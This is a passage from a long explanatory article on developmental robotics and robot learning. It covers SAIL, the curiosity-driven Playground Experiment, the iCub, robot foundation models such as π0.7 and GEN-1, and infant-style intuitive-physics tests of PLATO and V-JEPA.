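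The robot SAIL was about the size of a person, with one arm, two cameras and wheels. In one experiment, a teacher pushed it along the corridors of the engineering building while it linked what it saw to how it was moving. After four trips, the teacher began to let go, pushing only where the robot needed help. After about ten trips, it could drive along the corridors by sight alone. In another experiment, a trainer spoke a command and touched a sensor that produced the right movement, then switched to pressing a "good" or "bad" button. After 15 to 30 minutes, SAIL followed commands correctly about 90 per cent of the time. The rates for individual commands ranged from 80 per cent for closing the hand to 100 per cent for several others, though the trainer gave each arm and eye command only ten times.

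SAIL could also build on what it had learned. Once it had learned spoken commands for several gripper movements, the trainer could say a new command followed by the old ones, and SAIL learned to carry out the whole sequence when it heard the new command. Once it understood "turn left", the trainer could teach it a route using those words instead of pushing it.

These are respectable results for one program that contained no map of the building and no list of words, though its designers did give it reflexes, a way of extracting useful features from images, and a preference for the "good" button. But in *Science*, Weng and colleagues made a much larger claim, that such robots should be able to do any job people can teach them, and that this approach should be far more tractable than programming for particular tasks. SAIL's tasks were few and similar, since each required it to connect what it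 sensed to a movement it could already make. Weng and Zhang argued that ALVINN, an earlier neural network for driving, would have great difficulty in the same corridors, but they gave no trial results, so it's hard to say what SAIL gained by not being programmed for a particular task.

Weng's reasoning is close to Sutton's. The *Science* article recommends developmental principles because they are "simpler than the world around us", and Sutton later argued for building in only general methods because the world is endlessly complex. In *Some Basic Principles of Developmental Robotics*, Stoytchev (2009) derived five principles for the field from Sutton's earlier idea that an AI system can maintain knowledge only to the extent that it can check that knowledge itself.

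Weng's approach differed from the methods that later succeeded in how the machine was to use its experience. He required the robot to learn from each observation in real time, then discard the raw data. On his project page, he rules out batch processing, in which a program stores a large amount of data and goes over it repeatedly. Infants presumably have no such store, but computers do, and most deep learning depends on one. Weng went on to develop a series of networks modelled on brain development, and since 2021 he has published several papers arguing that deep-learning researchers commit misconduct when they train many networks and report only the luckiest.

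### The Playground Experiment

A robot without a task still has to decide what to do next. For SAIL, the trainer mostly made this decision. Pierre-Yves Oudeyer, Frédéric Kaplan and Verena Hafner, who did much of their work at Sony's computer science laboratory in Paris, wanted a robot that could decide for itself. In *Intrinsic Motivation Systems for Autonomous Mental Development* (2007), they pointed out that roboticists who taught in stages usually designed the easy versions of a task by hand. This might work for one or two tasks but not for thousands, and people are bad at guessing what will be easy for a robot.

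Their solution was an intrinsic motivation. An obvious candidate for the self-generated reward is surprise, so that the robot seeks out whatever it predicts worst. But a robot like this might discover that running into a wall makes it bounce unpredictably, and do it forever. Oudeyer and colleagues therefore rewarded learning progress, the rate at which the robot's predictions improve. The procedure repeats these steps:

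1. The robot predicts what its sensors will read after an action.
2. It acts, compares the prediction with the actual reading, and stores the squared error.
3. It works out how far its average error in situations of this kind has fallen lately. This fall is its reward.
4. It lists some possible next actions, estimates the progress each would bring, and usually takes the best. Occasionally it acts at random, which lets it find progress elsewhere.

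For a kind of situation $R$, the reward is

$$L_R(t) = \bar{e}_R(t-\tau) - \bar{e}_R(t)$$

where $\bar{e}_R(t)$ is the average of roughly the last 25 errors in $R$ and $\tau$ is typically 15 actions. To take some invented numbers, if the average error falls from 0.30 to 0.20, the reward is 0.10. In front of pure noise, the error might stay at 0.50, and for a skill the robot has mastered it might stay at 0.01. The reward is zero in both cases, so the robot loses interest in both.

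Without the restriction to one kind of situation, a robot would reward itself for switching from trying to grasp things to looking at a blank wall, because its errors would drop. The program works out the kinds of situation itself, starting with a single kind that covers everything. When that kind has collected enough examples, the program splits it in two, at whatever value of a sensor or action setting makes the outcomes within each half most alike. It splits the halves in the same way as they fill up.

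Oudeyer and colleagues first tried this on a simple simulated robot, in a world where some situations were impossible to learn about. Across 100 runs, the curious robot learned the interesting part of its world about 2.6 times faster than one that acted at random, and ended with smaller errors. It was also faster than traditional active learning, in which a program chooses the examples it expects to learn most from.

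They then put a real robot, Sony's dog-like AIBO, on a baby's play mat with some toys. It could turn its head, bash with a leg, and crouch to bite. Five numbers controlled these movements, two for the head, two for the bash, and one for the depth of the crouch. Its three yes-or-no sensors indicated whether it saw an object, had something in its mouth, or detected something swinging in front of it. It had no built-in knowledge that biting works only on a toy within reach, or that it had to look at a toy to detect that a bash had moved it.

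In the run described in detail, the robot first acted more or less at random. It then went through a period of just moving its head, then tried to bite in all directions, then bashed without looking at its target. After that it looked back and forth around one of the toys. Finally it concentrated on biting the toy it could bite and, later, on bashing the one it could bash, and it often succeeded at both, although nobody had given it either goal.

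A run on the real robot took most of a day, so Oudeyer and colleagues recorded several thousand actions, built a simulation from them, and ran the experiment 200 times in it. In 34 per cent of the runs, the simulated robot went through the full sequence, from looking to clumsy and then successful attempts at both biting and bashing. It reached a period of repeated successful biting in every run and a period of repeated successful bashing in 78 per cent.

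The stages are genuine in that no one programmed their timing, but they also reflect the designers' choices. Looking involves two numbers, biting three and bashing four, and the robot generally went from fewer to more. The toys carried printed tags that made them easy to see, and everything on the mat returned to its resting state after each action, so the robot never had to plan two steps ahead. The paper showed, as it set out to, that a drive for learning progress can organise a robot's behaviour into stages of growing complexity. The robot was still far from developing without limit, which the introduction gives as the field's long-term aim.

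### RobotCub and the iCub

Giorgio Metta worked on Cog as a postdoctoral researcher and had become a lecturer at the University of Genoa by the time Brooks reported to DARPA. He later helped lead RobotCub, which the European Union funded from 2004 with about €8.5 million over a little more than five years. The project aimed to study how cognition develops through a body and to build a child-sized humanoid that any laboratory could copy.

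The iCub is about a metre tall and has 53 degrees of freedom, 18 of them in its hands because its designers thought that handling objects was central to an infant's development. Cog, SAIL and most other robots of the period existed in one copy, so other groups could not easily repeat an experiment or add to it. The iCub's designers addressed this problem by publishing its mechanical drawings and software under open licences, and more than thirty iCubs eventually went to laboratories in Europe and beyond. The iCub also used YARP, a software library that Brooks had reported in use on six of MIT's robots and in Europe.

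The iCub was the most successful of these projects as a shared platform, but its skills are harder to assess as a whole. Different groups got iCubs to crawl, reach for things, grasp them and make facial expressions, and one iCub learned to shoot a bow and hit the middle of a target. It learned archery through a method suited to that particular problem, not by building on earlier skills. *Physical AI* observes that researchers in developmental robotics typically demonstrated mechanisms such as curiosity, imitation and retention of old skills one at a time and over short periods. The iCub gave them a shared body in which to combine these mechanisms, but they still had to do the work of combining them.

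### What the robots taught about infants

In *On the Impact of Robotics in Behavioral and Cognitive Sciences*, Oudeyer (2010) argued that building robots can change how scientists think about behaviour in animals and people. The Playground Experiment is an example. The AIBO had no timetable, yet its behaviour fell into stages, in an order that was regular but not identical from run to run. So the fact that infants go through stages in a fairly regular order is not, alone, evidence that a timetable in the genes switches on one ability after another.

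This result shows what is possible, and a robot experiment alone can't show much more. Infants might follow learning progress, novelty, or their parents' attention, and any of these might produce a similar sequence, so finding out which they follow requires testing infants. In *Discovering communication*, Oudeyer and Kaplan (2006) used a similar curious robot to make plausible the hypothesis that children discover communication through play. Oudeyer's page on *Curiosity, intrinsic motivation and information seeking* lists later experiments on human subjects, including one on how curiosity shows up in eye movements and one on how difficulty and novelty affect what people choose to explore. The robots' main contribution here was probably to give a vague word like "curiosity" a definition exact enough to test.

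Cog contributed less to the study of infants. Brooks and Stein had planned to build different theories of the brain into different robots and compare how they behaved. They would, for instance, vary how much a robot's preferences for certain sights and sounds were programmed rather than learned. The final report lists many skills that drew on human development, but no such comparison. A working robot built on an idea from psychology shows that the idea can be used, but a rival idea might have worked just as well.

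### Small computers and short childhoods

A defender of developmental design could say that these robots failed to become generally capable only because their computers were so slow. This argument is strong in Cog's case. Brooks and Stein's 256 processors would have managed at most about four billion simple instructions a second, and a single current AI chip can do more than 200,000 times as much. Control Engineering's *MIT's Bouncing Baby Robot* reported that Cog later moved to a network of 200 MHz PCs. SAIL's main computer was a PC with two processors and 512 MB of memory.

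Slow computers also affected which methods people chose. In 1991, Weng's group began a vision program called Cresceptron, which Weng's project page describes as a deep convolutional network, the kind of system that came to dominate computer vision two decades later. Weng and Zhang say that it could recognise complex objects against natural backgrounds but was inefficient, and that the group designed its next system to fix this. SAIL, the system after that, used a tree-like method fast enough to make ten steering decisions a second. With faster computers, the group might have kept using deep convolutional networks.

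The Playground Experiment, by contrast, was limited by robot time rather than computing power. Each action took about a second, and a run lasted most of a day. Oudeyer and colleagues calculated that three million experiences, about 34 days of continuous activity for their robot, would take up around 230 MB, and that an ordinary PC could run an update and make a prediction in a few milliseconds.

All of these robots had short childhoods. An infant who is awake for ten hours a day gets more than 3,600 hours of practice in a year, while SAIL learned its spoken commands in half an hour or less. A longer childhood would have required a person to supervise the robot and hardware durable enough to last. Brooks's group designed Domo to guard against overheating motors, broken cables and failing gears. For a later robot, a head called Mertz, the group's immediate goal was to have it run for days without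 supervision. Faster processors wouldn't have solved these problems, although they do make it easier to practise in simulation, as Oudeyer and colleagues did for their 200 runs.

More computing power would also have been of limited use to robots whose designers had simplified the world for them. The AIBO's three yes-or-no sensors could give only eight different readings. Once the robot could predict those, it had nothing more to learn, however large its computer. Such shortcuts were reasonable, because a robot of that period could hardly have learned from raw video in a day. Small computers and short experiments encouraged designers to build in structure, which then limited what bigger computers could have added. Sutton describes the same problem, though what these designers built in was often ordinary engineering, such as printed tags and skin-colour detectors, and had little to do with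 childhood.

These projects don't show that a childlike design does worse than a general one, because nobody gave both designs the same robot and the same hours. The closest comparison is the first experiment in the Playground paper, a simulation in which curiosity did better than both random action and traditional active learning. The advantage was real, but the simulated world was tiny and had unlearnable parts, which those active-learning methods were not suited to.

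### What lasted

Curiosity was the idea that spread furthest, though it didn't come only from developmental robotics. In 1991 Jürgen Schmidhuber had proposed rewarding improvement in prediction, as *Physical AI* notes, and Oudeyer and colleagues acknowledged his work and that of others on abstract problems. They added a way to measure progress within each kind of activity, which let a physical robot switch between several. They also made the connection to mainstream reinforcement learning explicit. In that framework, rewards can be generated inside the agent, so any existing algorithm can use learning progress as its reward. Andrew Barto, Sutton's collaborator on reinforcement learning, was working on intrinsic motivation around the same time, and Sutton now favours a reward of this kind too.

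The best-known later version, by Deepak Pathak and colleagues in 2017, left learning progress out. It rewarded deep-learning agents in video games for errors in predicting the consequences of their own actions. This reward is closer to the plain surprise that Oudeyer and colleagues had warned against, and it has the same weakness, now called the noisy-TV problem, in which an agent can find a screen of random static endlessly surprising. Researchers still use learning progress in agents that set their own goals, to decide what the agents practise next. *Physical AI* cautions that success in video games doesn't show how safe curiosity is for a physical robot, or how much wear it causes.

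Other ideas from this work survive less visibly. Cog's successors had springs and force sensors in their joints so they would give way when they bumped into something, and this compliance suits any robot that has to work near people. Roboticists also still let robots learn how their own bodies move, as Cog did with its arm and its new head. However, much of today's robot learning pools the experience of many robots instead of having each one learn only from its own.

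## Robots trained on large pooled datasets

Since about 2024, the leading way to teach robots to handle objects has been to train one large network, called a robot foundation model, on data from many robots and tasks, and then adapt it to particular jobs. The leading approach for walking is practice in simulation, and neither approach looks much like the childhood Weng planned for SAIL.

### How to build a robot foundation model

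Developers usually start with a vision-language network, which has learned from internet pictures and text to describe images and answer questions about them. For π0.7, a model from April 2026, the American start-up Physical Intelligence used a version of Google's Gemma 3 with four billion parameters, according to The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included*. Such a network can recognise a sweet potato or an oven mitt before it has controlled a robot. The developers then attach a smaller network (860 million parameters in π0.7) that outputs motor commands. Roboticists call the whole system a vision-language-action model.

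People then demonstrate tasks. An operator typically guides the robot by moving a second copy of its arms or a pair of hand controllers, while a computer records the camera images, the instruction and the movements. In training, the network receives the images and the instruction and predicts the operator's next movement. A common measure of its error is

$$\lVert a^{*} - \hat{a} \rVert^{2}$$

where $a^{*}$ is a list of numbers describing the movement the operator made and $\hat{a}$ is the network's prediction. Training reduces this error across all the recordings.

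A robot that has only learned to imitate has trouble recovering from mistakes. A small slip can leave it in a position that no operator got into, so it has no example to follow. Developers therefore let it practise, and use reinforcement learning to favour whatever works. Physical Intelligence added this stage in November 2025 with π\*0.6, which it trained into specialists for particular tasks. It then added records of the specialists' practice to the training data for π0.7, a single general model. π0.7 matched the specialists' success rates at folding laundry, making espresso and building boxes, and sometimes worked faster.

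According to Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (2026), simply merging data from different robots, people and practice runs gives poor results, because clumsy and expert attempts at the same job contain conflicting examples of what to do next. The company labeled the recordings with the speed and quality of the performance, and added pictures of how the scene should look at the end of each step. The network can then learn from a bad attempt without treating it as an example to follow. When the robot is at work, its instructions can specify a fast, high-quality performance, and a small world model generates the pictures.

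### Results from 2025 and 2026

Physical Intelligence has concentrated on unfamiliar situations. In April 2025, its π0.5 model could clean up kitchens and bedrooms that were new to it, though the company called the model "far from perfect". A year later, π0.7 folded laundry with a pair of heavy industrial arms, although its training data contained no examples of that robot folding laundry. It succeeded as often as expert operators did when they first tried the job with those arms. The operators had an average of 375 hours' experience controlling robots.

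When the company told π0.7 to load a sweet potato into an air fryer, the robot made a few false starts and did only part of the job. It did much better when a person talked it through each step. The company searched the training data and found only two of its own recordings of a robot closing an air fryer, along with some material from a public dataset. Some of what the robot learned about air fryers probably came from the internet data used in the first stage of training.

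The most detailed measurements of scale come from another robotics company, Generalist. For Generalist's *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction*, published in November 2025, the company collected 270,000 hours of recordings from thousands of homes, warehouses and workplaces. It pretrained models on different amounts of this data, then trained each of them further on 16 sets of tasks. The final prediction error on a given set of tasks followed the scaling law

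$$L(D) = \left(\frac{D_c}{D}\right)^{\alpha}$$

where $D$ is the number of recorded movement sequences in pretraining, and $D_c$ and $\alpha$ are constants that depend on the tasks. If $\alpha$ were 0.3, to take an invented value, halving the error would require about ten times as much data. If it were 0.1, halving the error would require about a thousand times as much.

Unlike the Chinchilla formula, this one has no term for error that remains however much data is added, so it implies that error will approach zero. It must eventually fail, because people's movements are not perfectly predictable. It also describes how well a model predicts movements, not how often a robot finishes a job. Generalist measured success rates separately in blind tests on real robots and found that more pretraining raised them too. Models with one billion parameters soon stopped improving, while those with six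 or seven billion continued to improve.

By April 2026, Generalist had more than half a million hours of data, which it used to train GEN-1. The recordings came from inexpensive devices that people wore while they worked, so pretraining involved no robots. The company then used about one hour of robot data for each new task. It published success rates for three tasks on which it had also tested GEN-0, with and without pretraining:

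| Task | GEN-0 without pretraining | GEN-0 | GEN-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servicing robot vacuum cleaners | 2% | 50% | 99% |
| Folding boxes | 13% | 81% | 99% |
| Packing phones | 42% | 62% | 99% |

The difference between the first two columns is the better evidence for pretraining. GEN-1 had more data and computation than GEN-0, but it also had better algorithms and practised by reinforcement learning, so the last column doesn't show how much scale alone contributed. Generalist says some other tasks it tried did not reach 99 per cent.

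In July 2026, Google DeepMind announced Gemini Robotics 2, a model that controls a humanoid's whole body, from feet to fingertips (Parada, *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*, 2026). Its successor, Gemini Robotics 2.5, followed in November. *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (凤凰网, 2026), a Chinese news report on the launch, reports that a humanoid on working Mercedes-Benz production lines picked metal brackets out of bulk bins and sorted them into containers with 96 per cent success. Another model kept track of the job while Gemini Robotics 2.5 moved the arms and hands. DeepMind did not disclose how many attempts the robot made or how fast it worked, so the figure is hard to compare with Generalist's.

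### Learning to walk in simulation

Walking needs fewer demonstrations, because a computer can simulate a robot's body and the ground well enough for it to learn by trial and error. Engineers run thousands of simulated copies of the robot at once, rewarding each for moving at a commanded speed and penalizing it for falling, jerking or wasting energy. They also vary the friction, body weight and motor strength from copy to copy. A controller that handles all these variations has a good chance of working on a real robot, which will differ from the simulation in ways nobody measured.

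In 2021, Nikita Rudin and colleagues at ETH Zurich used this method to train a four-legged robot to walk on flat ground in under four minutes, and on uneven ground in twenty, with a single graphics processor. Their simulated robots started on easy terrain. The program moved each robot to steeper slopes and higher steps when it got across, and back to easier terrain when it did badly. This is staged training, though each robot's pace was set automatically. DARPA also supported work on simulation-trained walking, in a programme inspired by infants.

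### Whose knowledge is it?

The overall trend fits Sutton's account. Cog had a separate program for each skill, whereas these models learn most of their behaviour in one general network, and larger networks with more data do better. Physical Intelligence reported in December 2025 that the ability to learn robot tasks from videos of people emerges as its models grow.

Demonstrations contain a lot of human knowledge, and they don't get cheaper as quickly as computation does. In late 2025, Generalist was adding more than 10,000 hours of recordings a week, which would take at least 250 people recording forty hours each. Its half a million hours of recordings equal about 137 years of an infant's waking time, at ten hours a day. Sutton could object to recordings of people folding boxes as he does to the text used to train language models, since a robot's own experience of handling objects is still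 mostly used only at the end of training.

Improving these robots also has something in common with Turing's plan. Physical Intelligence's October 2026 announcement, *Frontier Models for Every Robot*, describes the same cycle across many customers: collect demonstrations, train a model, test it on the robot, and use its failures to decide what to collect next. But Turing's experimenter would have corrected the child machine itself, whereas developers now make corrections through the data and leave the program mostly unchanged.

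Walking in simulation is closer to Sutton's examples. People wrote the simulator, but it serves the same purpose as the rules of Go, and it can generate as much experience as computing time allows. Its laws of motion are nearly true, so they are unlikely to limit the learner. The rewards contain more of the designers' ideas about walking. *Physical AI*'s topics under whole-body control include contact penalties, targets for the swinging leg, and "mirror regularization", which encourages the left and right sides to move alike.

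Researchers are also teaching robots again, in a way close to what Weng tried. After people had coached π0.7 through the air fryer task several times, Physical Intelligence trained a higher-level part of the system to produce the instructions itself, and the robot then did much better without a coach. SAIL's trainer had similarly used the words "turn left" to teach it a route. But π0.7 could follow detailed advice about an unfamiliar appliance because it had already learned from a vast pool of data, so its coaches only had to build on that general training.

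None of these experiments compares pooled training with a developmental design on the same robot, with the same hours of experience and the same computation. Generalist compared its models with each other, and Physical Intelligence compared π0.7 with its own specialist models and with human operators. The newer robots are far more capable than Cog or the iCub, but these experiments don't show how much of the difference comes from abandoning developmental design and how much from much larger budgets.

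### Brooks and the missing sense of touch

In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (September 2025), Brooks doubted that more data of the same kind would produce skilful hands, because the recordings leave out touch. He was thinking particularly of the humanoid makers Figure and Tesla, which planned to train robots on video of people doing chores.

His argument builds on his earlier reply to Sutton. He says that learning transformed speech recognition, image labelling and language only because engineers had first worked out how to present the data. Speech systems, for instance, commonly cut the sound into frames of about 25 milliseconds and split it into frequency bands before learning begins. These techniques came from the telephone industry, which needed to know which parts of a voice listeners need. Cameras and writing did a similar job for images and language. No comparable technology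 exists for recording, transmitting and replaying touch.

Brooks then uses a video from Roland Johansson's laboratory in Sweden to show how much people depend on touch. In it, a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. When her fingertips are anaesthetised, she fumbles and takes four times as long, although she can still see and has feeling in the rest of her hand. The hairless skin of a human hand has about 17,000 sensitive touch receptors, including about 1,000 at the tip of each finger. Robot operators usually get no sense of touch and can do little with the robot's fingers beyond opening and closing them, which is enough for folding towels. Brooks concluded that the first profitable humanoid with even minimal dexterity was more than ten years away.

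The match video is good evidence about people, but a robot might partly make up for missing touch in ways a person can't, such as with a wrist camera. The history also supports Brooks less than he suggests. He counts dividing text into tokens as human engineering, but by his own description a program chooses the tokens from statistics, and the numbers that represent them are also learned.

Robots with simple grippers have since done better than his argument suggested. He had cited a proposed Olympics for humanoids by his colleague Benjie Holson, a list of fifteen chores that included hanging up a shirt with one sleeve inside out. That December, Physical Intelligence announced in *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* that a fine-tuned model had solved "a series of very difficult manipulation challenge tasks". GEN-1 then packed phones into cases more than 100 times in a row. Generalist's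 recording devices may have helped, because the people who wear them can feel what they are handling, so their movements reflect touch even if the recording doesn't include it. Dyna Robotics (2026) instead pretrained a robot model on more than a million hours of first-person human video, and announced a scaling law of its own.

Hands with several fingers are still much less reliable. humanoid.guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control* lists DeepMind's results for a humanoid with such hands. It succeeded in 92 per cent of attempts at unscrewing a light bulb but only 36 per cent at screwing one in. Its success rate was 44 per cent at tying a bin bag, 40 per cent with a ziplock bag and 32 per cent with a dustpan. The gap between the two bulb tasks is roughly what Brooks would predict, since people find the start of a thread largely by feel. Gemini Robotics 2.5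 improved on DeepMind's earlier models, and its tests included tying a bow on a gift box. However, the Mercedes-Benz work was a trial and doesn't yet refute Brooks's forecast about profitable use.

Brooks objects more to the choice of data than to learning. He praised an MIT device that fixes a robot hand about ten centimetres from the wearer's own. The robot hand copies the wearer's finger movements and records what it touches, while the wearer feels the forces at the robot hand's joints. If devices like this become cheap enough to send to thousands of workplaces, developers could add touch data to the pool.

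## Infant knowledge as a blueprint: DARPA's Machine Common Sense programme

In October 2018, fourteen years after the work it funded on Cog ended, DARPA asked researchers to build machines with a toddler's knowledge. The goals and tests of the programme, Machine Common Sense, came from research on infants, but each team could decide how much knowledge to build in. Researchers elsewhere have used the same kind of test on systems that are given objects ready-made and on systems that must learn about them from video. Their results come closer to a direct comparison of built-in structure with general learning than any results from the developmental robots.

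### What babies expect

DARPA's call for proposals, *Machine Common Sense (MCS)* (2018), lists six domains of core knowledge: objects, agents, places, number, geometry and the social world. Some psychologists think each domain is a largely separate system, while others think the domains interact from the beginning of life. Both groups agree that the abilities appear early and that later learning builds on them.

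Babies can't report what they expect, so psychologists show them an event that breaks a physical rule and measure how long they look at it. This method is called violation of expectation. In an example from Quanta Magazine (2025), an experimenter hides a glass of water behind a board and then moves the board towards the glass. If the board seems to pass through the glass, many six-month-olds are surprised. *Intuitive physics learning in a deep-learning model inspired by developmental psychology* (Piloto, Weinstein and colleagues, 2022) describes an experiment with even younger babies. An object went behind one screen and came out from behind another without crossing the gap between them. Babies of two and a half months looked at this longer than at an object that crossed the gap normally.

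Longer looking is only indirect evidence, because a baby might just find one scene more interesting. Experimenters therefore make the two events as alike as they can. Babies may also show knowledge when they look that they don't show when they act. Studies of looking suggest that infants expect an obstacle to stop a falling object, but Moore, Oakes and colleagues (2022) point out in *Leveraging Developmental Psychology to Evaluate Artificial Intelligence* that two-year-olds who have to find the object reach for where it would have ended up without the obstacle.

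A model that predicts video can take a similar test. A researcher shows it two matched videos, one possible and one impossible, and measures how wrong its predictions are for each. Researchers call this error the model's surprise. Xu and Cai (2026), in *Probing Where Surprise Happens*, write the score for a pair as

$$S = E_{\text{impossible}} - E_{\text{possible}}$$

where $E$ is the average prediction error over a video. The model gets the pair right if $S$ is positive, so guessing would score about 50 per cent. The margin can be small. With invented errors of 0.42 for the impossible video and 0.40 for the possible one, the model passes, but a slight difference in the lighting might have changed the result.

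### What DARPA asked for

The call set out two strategies. Some teams would focus on objects, agents and places, and build a system that learns from experience "like a child". Others would build a system that learns by reading the web "like a research librarian", and didn't need to involve psychologists. Pretraining a language model now does much of what DARPA wanted from the second system.

DARPA wanted the childlike systems to have the abilities of an 18-month-old after four years. It divided these abilities into milestones, and evaluators would test each system at three levels: predicting what happens next, learning about something new, and solving a problem. The target for prediction rose from 30 per cent of the milestones in the first year to 80 per cent in the fourth. By the fourth year, the systems also had to match children on half of the problem-solving milestones. DARPA did not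 plan to drop teams just for missing these targets.

Each team needed experts in both AI and developmental psychology. Teams could build in an initial model of the world, have the system learn everything from scratch, or do something in between. The programme therefore didn't require teams to build in innate knowledge. Using infant knowledge to decide what to test doesn't add any structure to a machine, so the bitter lesson is a warning only to the teams that chose to build concepts in.

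Route Fifty's *Can common sense be built into AI?* (2018) described the programme as part of AI Next, a $2 billion DARPA campaign. That sum covered the whole campaign, and the call left the size of individual awards open, so the figure gives little indication of what Machine Common Sense cost.

### Testing machines like infants

Moore and colleagues, who belonged to one of the programme's evaluation teams, named their tests PIAGET, an acronym that recalls the Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget. By 2022 they had eight tasks based on violation of expectation, and they expected the programme to have about 40 tasks of various kinds by its end in 2024. Another evaluation team had published the Baby Intuitions Benchmark in 2021 to test whether an AI can work out the goals, preferences and actions of others. The programme's list of concepts about agents includes the ideas that agents prefer certain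 objects, act efficiently, and know only what they have seen or experienced.

PIAGET varies several features of a scene separately, as an experiment on infants would, to find out which of them make a system fail, whereas many benchmarks give each system one overall score. In the task on continuous motion, an object crosses a room by sliding straight across, sliding nearer or farther away, or flying in an arc. In half of the trials it briefly disappears on the way. Half of the trials have two screens that the object passes behind, and half use an object the system has never seen. These features combine into 24 kinds of trial.

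Babies arrive at a laboratory with months of ordinary experience but have never seen the experiment. To imitate this, the evaluators gave the teams a program that generated practice scenes. It produced only plausible scenes and left out some of the shapes, sizes and movements in the tests.

Moore and colleagues report patterns instead of scores because they wanted to explain the tests, not rank the systems. On average, the systems judged plausible scenes better when nothing hid the object, and they did better with straight paths than with arcs. Every system was more likely to classify a plausible scene as implausible than to make the opposite mistake, and the same bias appeared in all the tests of object knowledge. A high score on impossible scenes is therefore hard to interpret, because a system that rejects everything unfamiliar will catch most impossible events even if it has learned very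 little about objects.

Moore later looked back on the programme in *What Developmental Science brings to the creation of Artificial General Intelligence*, a talk described as a "post-mortem evaluation". The abstract mentions that the programme highlighted weaknesses of current AI, but doesn't list them or give any scores. Neither the paper nor the abstract shows whether any team reached the 80 per cent target, or whether the teams that built in more knowledge did better.

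The evaluators also planned tests in which a system has to act, for instance by going to the side of a room where it saw a reward disappear behind a screen. Such tests are useful because measuring where children look can give different results from measuring what they do. *MolmoSpaces-CommonSense* (2026) applies the idea to robots that handle objects, in tasks where the target is behind clutter, under a cover or inside a drawer.

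### Robots trained in simulation

DARPA (2022) publicised three robotics advances from the programme, all achieved "using only simulated training". A team at the University of California, Berkeley trained a four-legged robot to adapt to changing ground by sensing its own movement and position. Researchers at Oregon State University trained Cassie, a two-legged robot, to carry shifting loads such as sloshing liquid. Before the training, Cassie fell over immediately, but afterwards it walked on a treadmill for several minutes with four kinds of load. At the University of Utah, a robot hand grasped unfamiliar objects with more than 93 per cent success, compared with 78 per cent for existing methods.

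These were practical achievements, but they owed little to research on what infants know. According to the announcement, the Berkeley program used no domain knowledge, such as example paths for the robot or its feet to follow. It learned by practising in simulation, the general approach other laboratories were also using to teach robots to walk.

### PLATO, a model that receives objects

Piloto and colleagues, most of them at DeepMind, tested the value of built-in objects by training closely matched models with and without them. PLATO, the model with objects, processes short computer-generated videos. With each frame it receives outlines that mark every object and identify it from one frame to the next. One network compresses each object into a code of 16 numbers. A second network uses the current and earlier codes of up to eight objects to predict their codes in the next frame. The designers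 programmed in no rules about how objects move, so PLATO had to learn from 300,000 videos that objects are solid and don't vanish.

The two comparison models, called flat models, used one code for the whole scene. The larger one could represent each frame with as many numbers as PLATO, and its predictor had about four million more parameters than PLATO's.

The training videos never showed the specific events in the tests. To make an impossible test video, the researchers joined the start of one possible video to the end of another at a frame that both contained. The possible and impossible videos therefore had the same images and the same pairs of neighbouring frames, so a model needed information from more than the previous frame to tell them apart. The table gives the percentage of tests in which each model's surprise was greater for the impossible events.

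| Concept | PLATO | Larger flat model |
|---|---|---|
| Objects follow unbroken paths | 89% | 71% |
| Moving objects change direction only as inertia allows | 73% | 69% |
| Hidden objects still exist | 68% | 51% |
| Solid objects don't pass through each other | 72% | 50% |
| Objects keep properties such as shape | 66% | 49% |

The flat model's scores for unbroken paths and inertia also varied widely between training runs. PLATO needed fairly little data. Trained on a sixth of the videos, which the researchers equate to 28 hours of visual experience, it still averaged 75 per cent. The outlines alone were not enough, because PLATO's measured surprise was no higher for impossible events until its predictor had been trained. PLATO also passed three tests from another laboratory, which included unfamiliar objects such as rabbits and bowling pins.

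The infant researcher Susan Hespos, who wrote an editorial to accompany the paper, told Scientific American that learning from experience goes far, "but only so far". The experiment can't establish that limit. The flat models learned from a limited set of artificial videos, and Piloto and colleagues mention that the gap was considerably smaller in preliminary work with training videos more like the tests. They suggest that representing scenes as objects steers a model towards rules that also hold in new situations. If so, wider training might make built-in objects unnecessary.

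PLATO's outlines were also perfect and took no work to produce, since they came from the program that drew the videos. A robot's camera supplies no such outlines. Piloto and colleagues acknowledged this and hoped to add newer methods that learn to find and track objects in video.

### V-JEPA, a model that has to find them

Garrido, Ballas and colleagues (2025), in *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*, took the more general approach. Their model, Meta's V-JEPA, gets no outlines and has no separate place to store each object. It learns from ordinary videos in these steps:

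1. The training program hides part of a video.
2. A network called the encoder turns the visible part into a representation, a set of numbers that describes it.
3. A second network, the predictor, uses this to predict the representation of the hidden part.
4. A slowly changing copy of the encoder computes the actual representation of the hidden part, and training reduces the difference between the two.

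That difference is

$$\lVert p(f(x)) - \bar{f}(y) \rVert_1$$

where $x$ is the visible part, $y$ is the hidden part, $f$ is the encoder, $\bar{f}$ is its copy and $p$ is the predictor. The double bars mean that the absolute differences are added up. In a test of surprise, $x$ is the beginning of a video and $y$ is what happens next, so the researchers can use the same formula without further training.

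V-JEPA picked out the impossible video in 98 per cent of pairs from IntPhys, an earlier set of computer-generated tests based on infant research. It scored 66 per cent on a second benchmark, GRASP, and 62 per cent on a third, InfLevel. Untrained networks scored close to chance, as did a model that predicted pixels and two large models that answer questions about video, including Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. On videos that IntPhys keeps private, V-JEPA did at least as well as human volunteers on every property. *IntPhys* (2018) reports that both people and models made more errors when something hid the impossible event.

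A version of V-JEPA trained on just 128 hours of video still scored over 70 per cent on each IntPhys property. But computation made up for much of the missing data. Garrido and colleagues used as much computation as they did for larger collections, enough to process 30 years of video, so the model must have gone through the 128 hours about 2,000 times.

Garrido and colleagues conclude that a system can understand intuitive physics without hardwired core knowledge. The system's designers made an important choice to have it predict representations instead of pixels, but this choice contains no information about objects and would probably count as one of Sutton's meta-methods. The result doesn't show that infants learn in the same way. Piloto and colleagues note that some animals that are active soon after birth seem to have basic physical concepts from the start.

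V-JEPA's results were also uneven. It did well on tests where an object vanished or changed shape, but scored close to chance on collisions and on one solid object passing through another. Garrido and colleagues suggest that such interactions may be too rare in the training videos, or that a system may have to handle objects itself to learn how they interact.

### The scores on harder tests

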